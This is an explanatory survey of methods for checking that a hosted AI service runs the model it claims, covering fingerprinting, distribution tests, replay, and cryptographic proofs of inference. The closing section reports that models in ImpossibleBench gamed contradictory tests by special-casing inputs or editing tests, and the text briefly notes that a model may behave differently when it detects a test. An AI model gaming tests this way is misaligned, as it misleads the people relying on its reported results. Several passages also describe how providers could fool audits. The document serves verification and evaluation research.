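A bank that trusts its supplier still has to know that it is getting that supplier's model. Many customers use models that run on someone else's computers, and whoever runs them can save money by switching to a smaller or compressed one. Attestation would expose the switch, but only if the provider has the right hardware and agrees to use it. A customer with black-box access can still check for a switch using known answers, which for this purpose don't have to be correct, as long as the genuine model gives them and a different model probably doesn't.

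### Inputs that react to changed weights

*Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2019) presents the original design. A customer uploads an image classifier to a cloud service and later wants to know whether the service is still running the same weights. An intruder might have planted a backdoor, or the provider might have compressed the network to save storage. *VerIDeep* (2018), a longer version of the paper, cites a technique that shrinks one well-known network by a factor of 49 and lowers its accuracy by only 0.33 percent. An accuracy test on 10,000 pictures could easily miss a drop that small. Asking the provider for a hash of the file doesn't help either, because a dishonest provider can return the hash of the original.

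The customer needs inputs whose outputs change when the weights change. Let *f*(*W*, *x*) be the list of outputs that a network with weights *W* gives for input *x*, and suppose someone changes the weights by Δ*w*. The best test input is the *x* that maximises

‖*f*(*W* + Δ*w*, *x*) − *f*(*W*, *x*)‖²,

which is the sum of the squared changes in the outputs. The customer can't calculate this because she doesn't know Δ*w*. But if the change is small, each output *f*ᵢ moves by about

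*f*ᵢ(*W* + Δ*w*, *x*) − *f*ᵢ(*W*, *x*) ≈ *g*ᵢ · Δ*w*.

Here *g*ᵢ is the gradient, a list of how fast *f*ᵢ changes with each weight, and the dot means multiplying each entry by the change in the matching weight and adding up the results. If the changes to the weights are random and independent, with an average of zero and a typical size σ, then (*g*ᵢ · Δ*w*)² is on average σ²‖*g*ᵢ‖². Whatever σ is, the best input is the one that maximises

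*S*(*x*) = Σᵢ ‖∂*f*ᵢ/∂*W*‖²,

and the customer can calculate this from her own copy of the network.

He and colleagues start with an ordinary picture, work out which small change to each pixel would raise *S*, make those changes, and repeat, stopping before the picture looks noticeably different. The customer records the genuine network's answer to each finished picture and later sends the pictures to the service like any others.

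A small network shows why one picture may not be enough. It has two neurons and computes the absolute value of a number:

*y* = max(0, *w*₁*x*) + max(0, *w*₂*x*), with *w*₁ = 1 and *w*₂ = −1.

For the input 3, the first neuron outputs 3 and the second outputs 0, so *y* is 3. If someone changes *w*₂ to −0.9, the input 3 still gives 3. The second neuron still outputs 0 for every positive input, so the gradient with respect to *w*₂ is zero there and no positive input can expose the change. The input −3 exposes it because it gives 2.7 instead of 3. Both inputs have the same sensitivity, *S* = 9, but the output for each reacts to only one of the two weights.

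He and colleagues therefore generate a pool of 500 sensitive pictures and choose a few that together activate as many neurons as possible. They first choose the picture that activates the most neurons, then repeatedly add the one that activates the most neurons not yet covered. For the absolute-value network, this method picks a positive number and then a negative one. The measure is much the same as neuron coverage, but it is better justified here because small changes to an inactive neuron's weights cannot affect the output.

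He and colleagues tried the method on four kinds of alteration. One was a backdoor that made a face-recognition network misidentify anyone wearing a particular pair of glasses. Two others made a traffic-sign network misread stop signs, and the fourth was compression. The service returned only its top label for each picture, which is the hardest case for the customer. Three pictures detected each of the first three alterations at least 99.99 percent of the time. Compression was harder to detect. One picture missed it 49 percent of the time, but eight pictures missed it 0.04 percent of the time. The paper therefore claims a detection rate above 99.95 percent with fewer than ten pictures. The percentages come from choosing the test pictures 10,000 times, apparently against one altered network of each kind, so they are weaker evidence about other alterations.

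The method also needed fewer queries. One attack made the network read stop signs as a speed limit, and each ordinary picture had about a 6 percent chance of exposing it. Reducing the chance of a miss to one in 100 million took 309 ordinary pictures but only 3 sensitive ones, a 103-fold reduction and the largest in the paper. Detecting compression with the same confidence took 502 ordinary pictures or 31 sensitive ones.

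*VerIDeep*'s claim that customers can detect "arbitrary changes" to their models is too strong. The derivation assumes small random changes, and an attacker could choose changes for which *g*ᵢ · Δ*w* is zero. In the main experiments, He and colleagues calculated gradients only for the last layer's weights, because every attack known at the time changed that layer. The signature-based backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues described would also go undetected, because the altered network would return every recorded answer.

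Calculating the gradients also requires access to the weights. Paul and Zuzak (2025), in *Michscan*, point out that a customer who licenses a model without seeing its weights would have to trust the owner to supply the test inputs. For small chips, they propose measuring the power the chip draws while the model runs and comparing it with a recording from before deployment. Five runs were enough to detect every alteration they tried, with no false alarms in 1,600 test cases. Cloud customers can't use this method because they can't attach a probe to the provider's server.

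### Why language models don't repeat their answers

He et al. guarantee that their method never raises a false alarm, because an unaltered network always gives the same output for the same input. That was true of the image classifiers they tested, but most language model services can give different outputs for the same input.

One reason the same prompt can give different text is deliberate. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the service usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the service always picks the most probable token, so in theory the same prompt should always give the same text, but in practice it may not. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) cites an experiment in which one large model gave 80 different completions in 1,000 runs at temperature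 zero.

The remaining variation comes from rounding. Suppose a calculator keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100 twice and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds to 101. Computers round binary numbers in the same way, and a 16-bit format common in language models keeps only two or three decimal digits.

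Language models add up long lists of products, and the processor splits each list into parts. The split depends on the batch size, which is the number of users' requests the processor handles together, so the same prompt can produce slightly different sums at busy and quiet times. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, quoted by Willison (2025), concludes that changes in load, and therefore in batch size, are the main reason services vary even at temperature zero. Many engineers had instead blamed the unpredictable order in which parallel calculations finish. *LLM-42* (2026) describes how the small differences in the sums spread through the layers and from one token to the next until they change a token. Every later token depends on that one, so the two texts may then have little in common.

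Changing the hardware adds more variation. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains that different generations of graphics processors add numbers in different orders and round intermediate results differently, in ways the manufacturer hasn't documented. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found the variation especially large in models that reason at length before answering, because a tiny early difference can lead to a different chain of thought.

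Engineers can remove much of this variation by making the order of addition the same for every batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a widely available program that offers this option. *DiFR* (2025) notes that a verifier with the same model, software and type of processor could then replay a request and look for an exact match. But providers use different processors, software, temperatures, penalties for repeated words, and hidden instructions, so a customer who insisted on exact matches would reject many honest providers.

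### Comparing distributions instead of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares many answers from a service with many from the genuine model and tests whether both sets could come from the same distribution.

Imagine a prompt to which the genuine model answers "red" 80 percent of the time and "blue" 20 percent, while the service gives each answer half the time. Two answers from the genuine model match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two answers from the service match with probability 0.5, and so do one answer from each. The test combines these three numbers into a distance:

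(match within reference) + (match within service) − 2 × (match between them),

which is 0.68 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.18. If the service were running the genuine model, all three probabilities would be 0.68 and the distance would be zero. For longer answers, Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two answers have the same token.

Even two samples from the same model rarely give a distance of exactly zero. The auditor can therefore shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recalculate the distance each time. If the original distance is larger than 95 percent of the shuffled ones, she concludes that the distributions differ.

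Counting matches position by position loses some information. A model that answers "red red" half the time and "blue blue" the other half would look the same as one that splits its answers evenly between "red blue" and "blue red", because both put red in each position half the time. Gao and colleagues accept this weakness because the simpler count needs far fewer samples than a test that could eventually detect any difference.

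In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each, the test's median power, or chance of detecting a real difference, was 77.4 percent. The differences came from storing the weights less precisely or from adding a watermark, which is a hidden statistical pattern in the text. The test had much less power when the change was only from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. Replacing the model with an unrelated one was almost always detectable, but swaps between some models in Meta's Llama family went undetected about a quarter of the time.

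Gao and colleagues then tested commercial services in the summer of 2024. They could run the genuine Llama models themselves because Meta publishes the weights. Of 31 endpoints (a particular provider's service for a particular model), 11 gave answers that differed from the reference, some by more than an entirely different model's would have. The 5 percent false-alarm rate used in the researchers' simulations would explain only one or two of the 11. But a provider may have compressed a model, added a watermark or set it up wrongly, and the test can't distinguish between these causes. It does show that the customer isn't getting the reference distribution, which is a fair complaint even if the provider didn't mean to cheat.

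### Asking a model to pick a number

Language models are bad at choosing at random, and their biases differ from model to model. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked 165 models for a random number between 1 and 100. Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times, while Claude Sonnet 5 mostly answered 47. Bruckner used ten such tasks in four languages, including naming a colour and flipping a coin, and treated the frequencies of each model's answers as its fingerprint. Collecting about 326,000 answers cost $34.44.

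To verify a service, an auditor measures how far its fingerprint is from the genuine model's and accepts the service if the distance is below a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces the number of impostors accepted but increases the number of honest services rejected. At the threshold where the two error rates were equal, each was 7.3 percent with all 40 combinations of task and language, and 10.6 percent with eight combinations, or about 120 one-word answers.

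An error rate of 7.3 percent is too high to support an accusation. If 50 of 1,000 services were impostors, the test would flag about 46 of them, along with about 69 honest services. The real error rate may also be higher, because Bruckner calculated it by comparing two halves of the same model's answers. Verification was less reliable when the reference came from a different provider. Of 34 pairs of providers that claimed to serve the same model, ten were further apart than the closest 5 percent of pairs of different models. Bruckner treats these as anomalies that may have innocent explanations.

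Parikh's method identifies which model is running, rather than only accepting or rejecting a claim about it. He asked 94 models to name everyday things, such as a smell or a poet, and recorded how often each model gave each answer. Given new answers, he calculates how probable they are under each model's record and picks the model for which they are most probable. He adds a small amount to every count so that a single answer a model hasn't given before doesn't rule it out. With forty one-word answers, the method identified the right model 92.5 percent of the time, compared with 1.1 percent by chance.

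Parikh then tested 96 endpoints for 13 open models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many providers. All but four matched the advertised model. One of the four was listed as Llama 4 Maverick, but its answers matched Gemma 4, a Google model. Models divide text into tokens differently, and the endpoint billed 20, 43 and 24 input tokens for three messages, which matches Gemma 4's counts exactly. Maverick's counts are 15, 40 and 21. Two of three replies from the endpoint also identified the model as Gemma 4. The provider told Parikh that it served Meta's official release, but didn't address the token counts.

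Another mismatch probably had an innocent explanation. An endpoint for Kimi K2.5 gave answers that matched the older Kimi K2, but so did other providers of Kimi K2.5 when Parikh turned off reasoning. The endpoint may therefore have been serving the right weights with reasoning turned off. Parikh couldn't explain the other two mismatches.

### Services with no documented source

Results were much worse among resellers that don't say where their answers come from. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", which sell access to models such as GPT-5 at a discount or in countries where the developers don't offer them. They found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 academic papers. If a service substitutes another model, a paper that relied on it may report results for the wrong model.

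Zhang and colleagues tested eight models on each of three services with a fingerprinting program, which sends a fixed set of questions and finds the known model with the most similar answers. Of the 24 endpoints, 11 matched the wrong model. On two services, GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model. To check their methods, Zhang and colleagues also set up endpoints whose real models they knew. The fingerprinting program wrongly flagged 3 percent of honest cases and missed 5 percent of substitutions. Gao and colleagues' test wrongly flagged 4.67 percent and missed 18.67 percent.

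Testing error is unlikely to explain 11 failures out of 24, because the controlled trial produced so few false alarms. But the three services were popular examples, not a random sample, so the result doesn't give the rate of substitution among all resellers. It also doesn't contradict Parikh's much lower figure, because he tested providers of open models on a marketplace that discloses its routing.

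An ordinary exam might not have exposed the substitutions, because different models can get similar scores. One endpoint advertised as GPT-4o-mini most resembled the open model Qwen2.5-7B. On graduate-level science questions, the real GPT-4o-mini scored 44.61 percent and Qwen2.5-7B scored 42.93 percent. The gap was wider on competition mathematics, where GPT-4o-mini scored 14.44 percent and Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.33 percent.

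### Detecting occasional substitution

A provider could also cheat on only some requests. If it sends one request in ten to a cheaper model, 90 percent of the auditor's sample is genuine, and the overall distribution of responses hardly changes. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) therefore looks for individual responses that the claimed model would be unlikely to write.

The auditor runs her own copy of the claimed model over each response. At each token *t*, she calculates the surprisal *s*ₜ, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives that token. She also calculates the average surprisal *H*ₜ and variance σₜ² that the model's own choices would have at that point. The response's score is

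*z* = Σ(*s*ₜ − *H*ₜ) / √(Σσₜ²).

A response from the claimed model should usually score near zero. A response from another model may contain several words that are improbable under the claimed model, which gives it a high score.

An honest provider that uses a different temperature or hidden instructions will also get unusual scores, but these choices tend to shift all the scores together. The auditor removes most of this shift by finding the temperature at which the scores add up to about zero. She then counts the responses that still score above 3. To set a limit for this count, Mei and colleagues generated responses from the genuine models under 16 to 19 plausible configurations, and chose a number that each configuration would exceed at most 5 percent of the time. The limits ranged from 5 to 8 responses out of 200.

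They tested the method on 26 endpoints that they had classified as honest from documentation and a short probe. The highest false-alarm rate among these was 6.9 percent. They then mixed in answers from cheaper models. With 200 requests and 10 percent substitution, the method detected the substitution at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute model and request settings. In the other three, the substitute was the previous release of the claimed model. One of these was never detectable at 10 percent substitution, even with 400 requests.

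When Mei and colleagues adjusted Gao and colleagues' test to accept the same range of honest configurations, it detected no substitution at the 10 percent rate. Mei and colleagues designed the competing method and had to adapt the older test, but their comparison shows how much sensitivity a test can lose by allowing for honest variation. A test with a single reference can be very sensitive if it is allowed to reject honest providers. Parikh cites another 2026 study in which hidden instructions made Gao and colleagues' test reject honest models 67 percent of the time.

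Mei and colleagues' method requires the claimed model's weights, so a customer can't use it to check a closed model such as GPT-5. Bruckner's and Parikh's methods need only reference answers from a source the auditor trusts, such as the developer's own service.

### What a match proves

A match shows that a service behaves like the reference model on the test queries, but the service may behave differently on others. The fingerprinting program correctly identified Gemini 2.5 Flash on all three shadow services, and Gao and colleagues' test found no difference on a set of mathematics problems. But the model's accuracy on medical exam questions was 83.82 percent on Google's own service and about 37 percent on each of the three shadow services. Zhang and colleagues couldn't determine why.

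Even a match on every possible input wouldn't prove that the weights are the same. In the absolute-value network, doubling *w*₁ and halving what the first neuron adds to the total would leave every output unchanged. Similar behaviour doesn't reveal a model's history either. Writer, a software company, sells Palmyra X5 as its own model, but Bruckner found its answers as close to those of an open Qwen model as two halves of one model's answers usually are to each other. Parikh found the same resemblance with different questions, but he cautions that it doesn't prove one model came from the other.

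A match also isn't evidence that the model is good. If the genuine model has a backdoor or gives bad medical advice, a faithful copy will still match it.

A provider that recognises the test can pass it without serving the right model to anyone else. Bruckner considers a provider that, much like Volkswagen, cheats by sending known audit questions to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. He argues that an auditor can keep rewording everyday questions, so the provider would have to imitate the genuine model on so many questions that it might as well run that model. But he hasn't tested how well the fingerprint survives rewording. One-word questions also cost little to answer with the genuine model, so a provider could send it every very short request and save money on the long ones. The audit by Mei and colleagues is harder to evade in this way because it can use ordinary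 conversations and longer replies.

A provider can also change models after the audit. Zhang and colleagues warn that passing during one period doesn't show that a service will stay consistent. Repeating the test is affordable, since Parikh's main audit cost $7.20 in total. A customer can run it at irregular times and mix its questions with her normal requests. This gives her better evidence about the service as a whole, but she still won't know which model wrote any particular answer.

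## Checking a neural network's outputs one at a time

Fingerprints show how a service behaves over many answers, but a customer may care about a single one. Blum's checkers check one output at a time, and a customer can apply the same idea to a neural network after deciding what counts as correct. For example, the two-number sorting network with one weight changed from 1 to 0.9 turns 5, 2 into 2.5, 4.5. This output is correct if the specification is these changed weights, because it is exactly what they compute, but wrong if the specification is the sorting task, because the sorted list is 2, 5.

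A customer who suspects that her provider has switched models needs to check whether the output is what the original model's weights produce. This is possible for any question, because the arithmetic always has a definite result. Knowing whether to believe the answer requires checking that it does the task correctly, and for many tasks nobody has a way to do that.

### Running the model again

The most direct way to check a reply against the model's weights is replay, in which a verifier runs her own copy of the model on the same prompt. She already has the reply, so she can compute the probabilities at every position in one parallel pass instead of generating the text token by token. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) say in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that such a pass typically processes tokens three to ten times faster than generation does.

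Services pick tokens at random, so an honest provider's reply can still contain an unlikely token. Rinberg and colleagues and *DiFR* remove most of this uncertainty by having the provider and the verifier share a seed, the starting value for a program's random numbers. One common sampling method draws a number between 0 and 1 and goes down the list of tokens until their probabilities add up to more than that number. If "red" has probability 0.6, "blue" 0.3 and "green" 0.1, a draw of 0.72 always gives "blue". Rounding might change the 0.6 to 0.601 on the verifier's machine, but 0.72 would still give "blue". An honest provider's token is likely to differ from the verifier's only if the draw is very close to a boundary, such as 0.6005. The verifier can therefore tolerate mismatches near a boundary and treat others as suspicious.

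With a shared seed and 300 tokens of output, a checker can almost perfectly detect a model compressed to 4-bit numbers. Subtler deviations take more text to detect, and *DiFR* recommends batches of 5,000 to 10,000 tokens. The result then applies to the whole batch, so a provider could alter one short reply with little risk of being caught.

The provider can also send a compressed record of the network's internal values, which reveals even slight compression of the network within a token or two. But Rinberg and colleagues point out that a dishonest provider can fool methods that rely only on internal values by writing any text it likes, running the genuine model over that text, and sending the resulting record. The record would match even though the model didn't write the text. *DiFR* therefore suggests using both checks when the stakes are high.

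Replay requires the weights and a machine large enough to run them, so for a closed model only the developer or an auditor it trusts can do it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how a customer who has neither can settle a dispute between two providers if at least one is honest. If the providers return different answers, the customer compares their intermediate results halfway through the computation. If these agree, the first disagreement lies in the second half, and otherwise it lies in the first. She keeps halving the part that contains it until she reaches a single step, which she checks herself. A computation of a billion steps takes about 30 comparisons. But both providers must do exactly the same arithmetic, or harmless rounding differences will look like disputes.

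### Checking a long sum in a few rounds

An interactive proof lets the verifier check an output without rerunning the computation. The graph checker's test of a "no" answer is based on the same idea. For a neural network, the provider acts as the prover. The main tool is the sum-check protocol, which dates from around 1990 and suits neural networks because most of their computation is adding up products of weights and inputs.

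Suppose a neuron has the weights 1, 2, 3, 1 and the inputs 2, 1, 4, 3. The prover claims that the products add up to 19, which is correct. To check this, pair the first entry in each list with the third, and the second with the fourth, and draw a straight line through each pair. The line for the first and third weights is 1 + 2*t*, which equals 1 when *t* = 0 and 3 when *t* = 1. The line for the other two weights is 2 − *t*, and the lines for the inputs are 2 + 2*t* and 1 + 2*t*. Multiplying the matching lines and adding gives

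*g*(*t*) = (1 + 2*t*)(2 + 2*t*) + (2 − *t*)(1 + 2*t*) = 4 + 9*t* + 2*t*².

At *t* = 0 this is the sum of the first two products, and at *t* = 1 it is the sum of the last two. The prover sends the coefficients 4, 9 and 2, and the verifier confirms that *g*(0) + *g*(1) = 4 + 15 = 19. She then picks a random value of *t*, say 5, and computes *g*(5) = 99. At *t* = 5 the lines give the weights 11 and −3 and the inputs 12 and 11, so the prover now has to show that

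11 × 12 + (−3) × 11 = 99.

One round has replaced a claim about four products with a claim about two.

If the prover had claimed 20 instead, it would have had to send a different polynomial, such as 5 + 8*t* + 2*t*², whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 20. At *t* = 5 this gives 95, so the prover would enter the next round with a false claim about the shorter sum. That claim would be true only if the verifier picked *t* = 1, where the two polynomials agree. Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree at no more than two values of *t*. If the numbers wrap round at a large prime *p* and the verifier picks *t* at random from all *p* of them, a false claim leads to a true one in the next round with probability at most 2/*p*. A sum of 1,024 products takes ten rounds, so the prover's chance of getting a false sum accepted is at most 20/*p*. With a prime of about 255 bits, this is less than one in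 10⁷⁵.

The prover must send each polynomial before it receives the random number, for the same reason that Freivalds's test makes its random choices after the program returns its answer. The prover can produce a proof that anyone can check later by deriving each number from a hash of everything it has sent so far. If it changes a message, the number changes too.

After the last round, the verifier needs one value that combines all the weights and one that combines all the inputs. She would have to read every weight to compute the combined weight value herself, so the model's owner supplies it and proves that it matches a commitment to the weights, a short string published in advance that fixes them all. The inputs to one layer are the outputs of the layer before it, so the claim about them becomes the next claim to check. The verifier works backwards until she reaches the input she supplied.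 This method is the GKR protocol, named after Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum, who published it in 2008.

### From small networks to language models

Zahra Ghodsi, Tianyu Gu and Siddharth Garg applied interactive proofs to neural networks in *SafetyNets* (2017). Their system handled matrix multiplication and layers built from polynomials. Most networks also contain steps that aren't polynomials, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, and language models have several more.

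One solution is to redesign the model. Liang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference*, use a kind of transformer, the usual design for language models, that separates a polynomial backbone from a small set of correction values. They proved the backbone's computation for two small models on texts of eight tokens. Proving one of the smaller model's eight blocks took about 41 seconds. Verifying that proof took 0.21 seconds, 2.3 times as long as rerunning the block, so the verifier saved no time but didn't need to store the weights. The proof doesn't cover how the model produced the correction values or chose a token, and Liang and colleagues say they have not proved a language model's output from start to finish.

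*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) instead keeps existing models and puts the awkward steps into tables. Each table lists every allowed input to a step with its correct output, and the prover shows that every input-output pair it used is in the table. The proof for one 16,384-token text involves about 700 billion of these lookups.

Proofs need exact numbers, so Solberg converts the model to whole-number arithmetic in which every rounding step has one correct result. The numbers wrap around at a prime of about two billion, which makes the proof fast but creates a way to cheat. For example, if numbers wrapped around at 20, a check that accepts 2 would also accept 22. Solberg therefore adds limits that keep every intermediate result too small to wrap around.

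The proof covers the whole reply, including where it stops and how the random draws determined each token. According to Solberg's analysis, the chance that a false claim survives any one round is about one in 10³¹, if the hash function behaves like a random one. The main drawback for the customer is that she gets the converted model, which differs slightly from the original. For Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, the two versions had the same most probable next token at 86.3 percent of positions. On two newer Qwen models, conversion changed the scores on a multiple-choice exam and a set of mathematics problems by less than two percentage points.

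### Keeping the weights secret

A company whose weights are trade secrets won't want its proofs to reveal them. Solberg estimates that a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 of his proofs. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by convincing the verifier that a claim is true without revealing anything else.

The two chains of points from the graph checker show how this is possible. Suppose Ann knows a relabelling that turns graph *G* into graph *H* and wants to prove that one exists without showing it. She shuffles the labels of *G* to make a third graph, *K*, and sends *K* to the verifier. The verifier tosses a coin to decide whether to ask for the relabelling from *G* to *K* or the one from *H* to *K*. Ann can supply either. If no relabelling turned *G* into *H*, *K* could match only one of them, so Ann would fail half the time, and 20 rounds would almost certainly expose her.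 But each answer on its own is a random relabelling, which the verifier could have produced herself by shuffling the graph she asked about.

Zero-knowledge proofs for neural networks similarly hide the weights behind random numbers, and until recently they were very slow. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024), proving one run of a language model with only 250,000 weights took 46 minutes and required a 219-gigabyte prover's key. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer separately, and each proof is a few kilobytes however wide the layer is. The paper projects that a proof for GPT-2, a model from 2019, would take about two minutes on 12 graphics processors, but it does not measure this.

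FlashProve, a system from the AI company Anthropic, works on a much larger model. Solberg reports that it proves runs of Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion weights and uses about 16 billion for each token. Its designers verified the protocol's mathematics in Lean, but not the programs that carry it out. By default, a proof confirms only one token, the most likely next token after a given text. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but to a looser standard than exact agreement. FlashProve also doesn't check random sampling, and it accepts a reply that the provider has cut short. Solberg designed a competing system, so an independent comparison would be useful.

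### Checking random paths through the network

Anchuri and colleagues give up exactness so that proving takes almost no extra computation. As the provider runs the model, it records the output of every neuron and commits to the record. The verifier then picks one neuron in the last layer at random. The provider reveals that neuron's output, the outputs that fed into it, and the weights between them, with evidence that these match the commitments. The verifier recomputes the neuron's output, picks one of the neurons that fed into it, and repeats the check until she reaches the input.

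Checking single neurons would have been simpler, but two different models often behave alike in their early layers, so many of these checks would pass even though the models differ. A path always includes the later layers, where the differences are larger. In a test with Llama 2, the average difference between the base model and its chat version was about 0.01 to 0.09 in the first blocks and about 0.27 in the last. Every sampled path exposed a difference. Anchuri and colleagues also tried to forge records that would pass, and failed on every one of about 3.5 million paths. The test didn't include a lightly compressed copy of the same model, whose values would be closer to the original's.

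The method offers much weaker protection against a provider that falsifies the record itself. If the provider alters one neuron in a layer of 4,096 and makes everything after it consistent, a random path has only a 1 in 4,096 chance of passing through that neuron. By the 3/*n* rule, a 95 percent chance of catching the change takes about 12,300 paths. The scheme suits a customer who worries that her provider is saving money with a cheaper model, which it would probably catch quickly, but not one who worries that someone has tampered with a particular reply.

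| Method | What the verifier needs | Reported cost | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay with a shared seed (*DiFR*) | The weights, the seed and a machine that can run the model | One more pass over the text | A few altered tokens in a large batch |
| Random paths (Anchuri and colleagues) | A commitment to the weights | 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the record for a 7-billion-weight model, and a 3.4-megabyte proof | A record falsified at a few neurons |
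| Exact proof (Solberg) | A commitment to the weights | 92.5 seconds and 6.4 cents to prove 4,096 tokens of a 32-billion-weight model, and 19 seconds to verify a proof of about 141 megabytes | Practically no error in the computation, but secret weights leak over many proofs |
| Zero-knowledge proof (FlashProve, as Solberg describes it) | A commitment that hides the weights | About 111 tokens a second on one processor, in batches, and about 19 megabytes per request | By default, errors in any token except the one checked |

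Producing Solberg's proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. That is too much overhead for every chatbot message, but 6.4 cents is a small price for evidence about a loan decision or a medical report. Trusted execution environments are far cheaper for routine use, but the customer has to trust the hardware and whoever has physical access to it.

### Tying a published score to a model

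A commitment to the weights also lets others check published test results. Without one, a developer could test one model and sell another, or invent the score. South and colleagues propose that the developer prove each answer on the test and attach a hash of the weights to every proof. Anyone can then confirm that a single model gave all the answers and that the score is right. When the developer later answers a customer's question, it can supply a proof with the same hash to show that the answer came from the tested model.

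The developer can send a reply at once and prove it later, or prove it only if a customer challenges it. If the developer uses a cheaper model for one request in ten and a customer challenges 30 replies at random, she has about a 96 percent chance of catching at least one substitution. The developer must not know which replies she will challenge until it has sent them. At Solberg's price, proving the answers to a test of 1,000 questions, each with a text of 4,096 tokens, would cost $64.

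A developer can publish every answer with its proof or only a proof of the total score. Publishing only the score keeps competitors from training on the answers, but it can hide important detail. South and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition system that is accurate overall but much more accurate for white and male faces. Someone could discover this from the individual answers but not from the proven total.

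The hash also does not fix weaknesses in the test. A genuine score will still mislead customers if the model memorised the questions or behaves differently when it detects a test.

### Proofs that a program can check

All the methods so far would certify a false answer if the model really produced it. Checking whether an answer is correct requires a precise definition of a correct answer and a quick way to recognise one, and mathematical problems often have both.

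Lean, which confirmed some of Mohsenvand's proofs, requires the theorem and its proof to be written in a formal language. A small program called the kernel then checks every step. The proof is a certificate in McConnell and colleagues' sense, so the result of the check doesn't depend on whether a mathematician or a language model wrote it.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it hadn't made public, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with Lean proofs. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, in The Next Web, reports OpenAI's warning that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. The same model wrote all the manuscripts, but readers have much stronger grounds for believing the theorems that Lean has checked. For the rest, they have to rely on experts, who take far longer to check a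 proof than a program does.

A reader of a Lean proof still has to check that the formal theorem means what the manuscript claims. For example, Lean's subtraction for counting numbers never goes below zero, so 2 − 5 is 0, and a theorem that uses this subtraction may differ from the one its author had in mind. A theorem can also be empty because nothing meets its conditions. If the conditions require a number to be greater than 5 and less than 3, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion. Reading the statement takes much less work than reading the proof, but no program can confirm what the author meant.

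### Training a model to prove its answers

*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), by Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum, proposes training models to supply their own certificates. It calls a model self-proving if, on most inputs, the model gives the right answer and proves it to a fixed verifier. The verifier must also be sound, meaning that no model can get it to accept a wrong answer on any input, except with a small probability. The model's average performance depends on its training, but the protection against wrong answers comes from the verifier alone.

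The researchers tested the idea on greatest common divisors, using a small transformer with 6.3 million weights and numbers up to 10,000. The certificate was a pair of multipliers, like the −2 and 3 that the program returned with the divisor 3 for 30 and 21 in the earlier example. A model trained to give only the divisor was right 99.8 percent of the time but gave no proof of its answers. When the training examples included the multipliers, the model gave a valid proof for 60.3 percent of inputs. Further training that rewarded it whenever the verifier accepted its proof raised this to 78.3 percent. Training on examples that also included the intermediate steps of Euclid's method for finding the divisor worked best, producing valid proofs for 96.0 percent of inputs.

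In the remaining 4 percent of cases, the model had often found the right divisor but got a multiplier wrong. If it had returned 3 with the multipliers −2 and 4, the check would have given 24 instead of 3, and the verifier would have rejected a correct answer. The user loses an answer in such cases, but the verifier never accepts a false one. A few lines of ordinary code can find common divisors, so the experiment mainly shows that a network can learn to produce certificates. Extending it to a harder task requires a sound verifier for that task.

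### Code that passes its tests

Programmers usually judge code by running tests, and AI companies do the same with code that models write. SWE-bench Verified, for years a leading measure of coding ability, consists of 500 problems from real software projects. A model receives the project's code and a description of a fault, and it succeeds if its repair passes a set of tests. Each set covers only a few inputs, so it is a much weaker specification than the one for sorting or common divisors.

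Tests can accept incorrect repairs. They can also reject correct ones, for example by requiring a function name that the problem never mentions. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, just over a quarter of the set. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4 percent of the audited problems had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the whole set. The rate is probably lower among the unaudited problems, which models failed less often, because faulty tests make failure more likely. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, and concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well.

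Tests may also accept wrong code. The lookup table that stored five answers for a multiplication program would pass any test limited to those five inputs, and a language model can write such a table. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) measures how often models exploit tests in this way. It changes coding tasks so that the tests contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might call for a function that counts the vowels in a word, while a test expects 3 for "apple". A correct solution returns 2 and fails, so a model can pass only by ignoring the instructions, perhaps by adding a special case for "apple" or editing the test.

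Leading models cheated frequently on these tasks, and stronger models generally cheated more than weaker ones. The tasks can't be passed honestly, so the results don't show how often models cheat when an honest solution exists. But the results suggest that a fixed set of tests may become less reliable evidence as models improve, because more capable models are better at finding ways around the tests.

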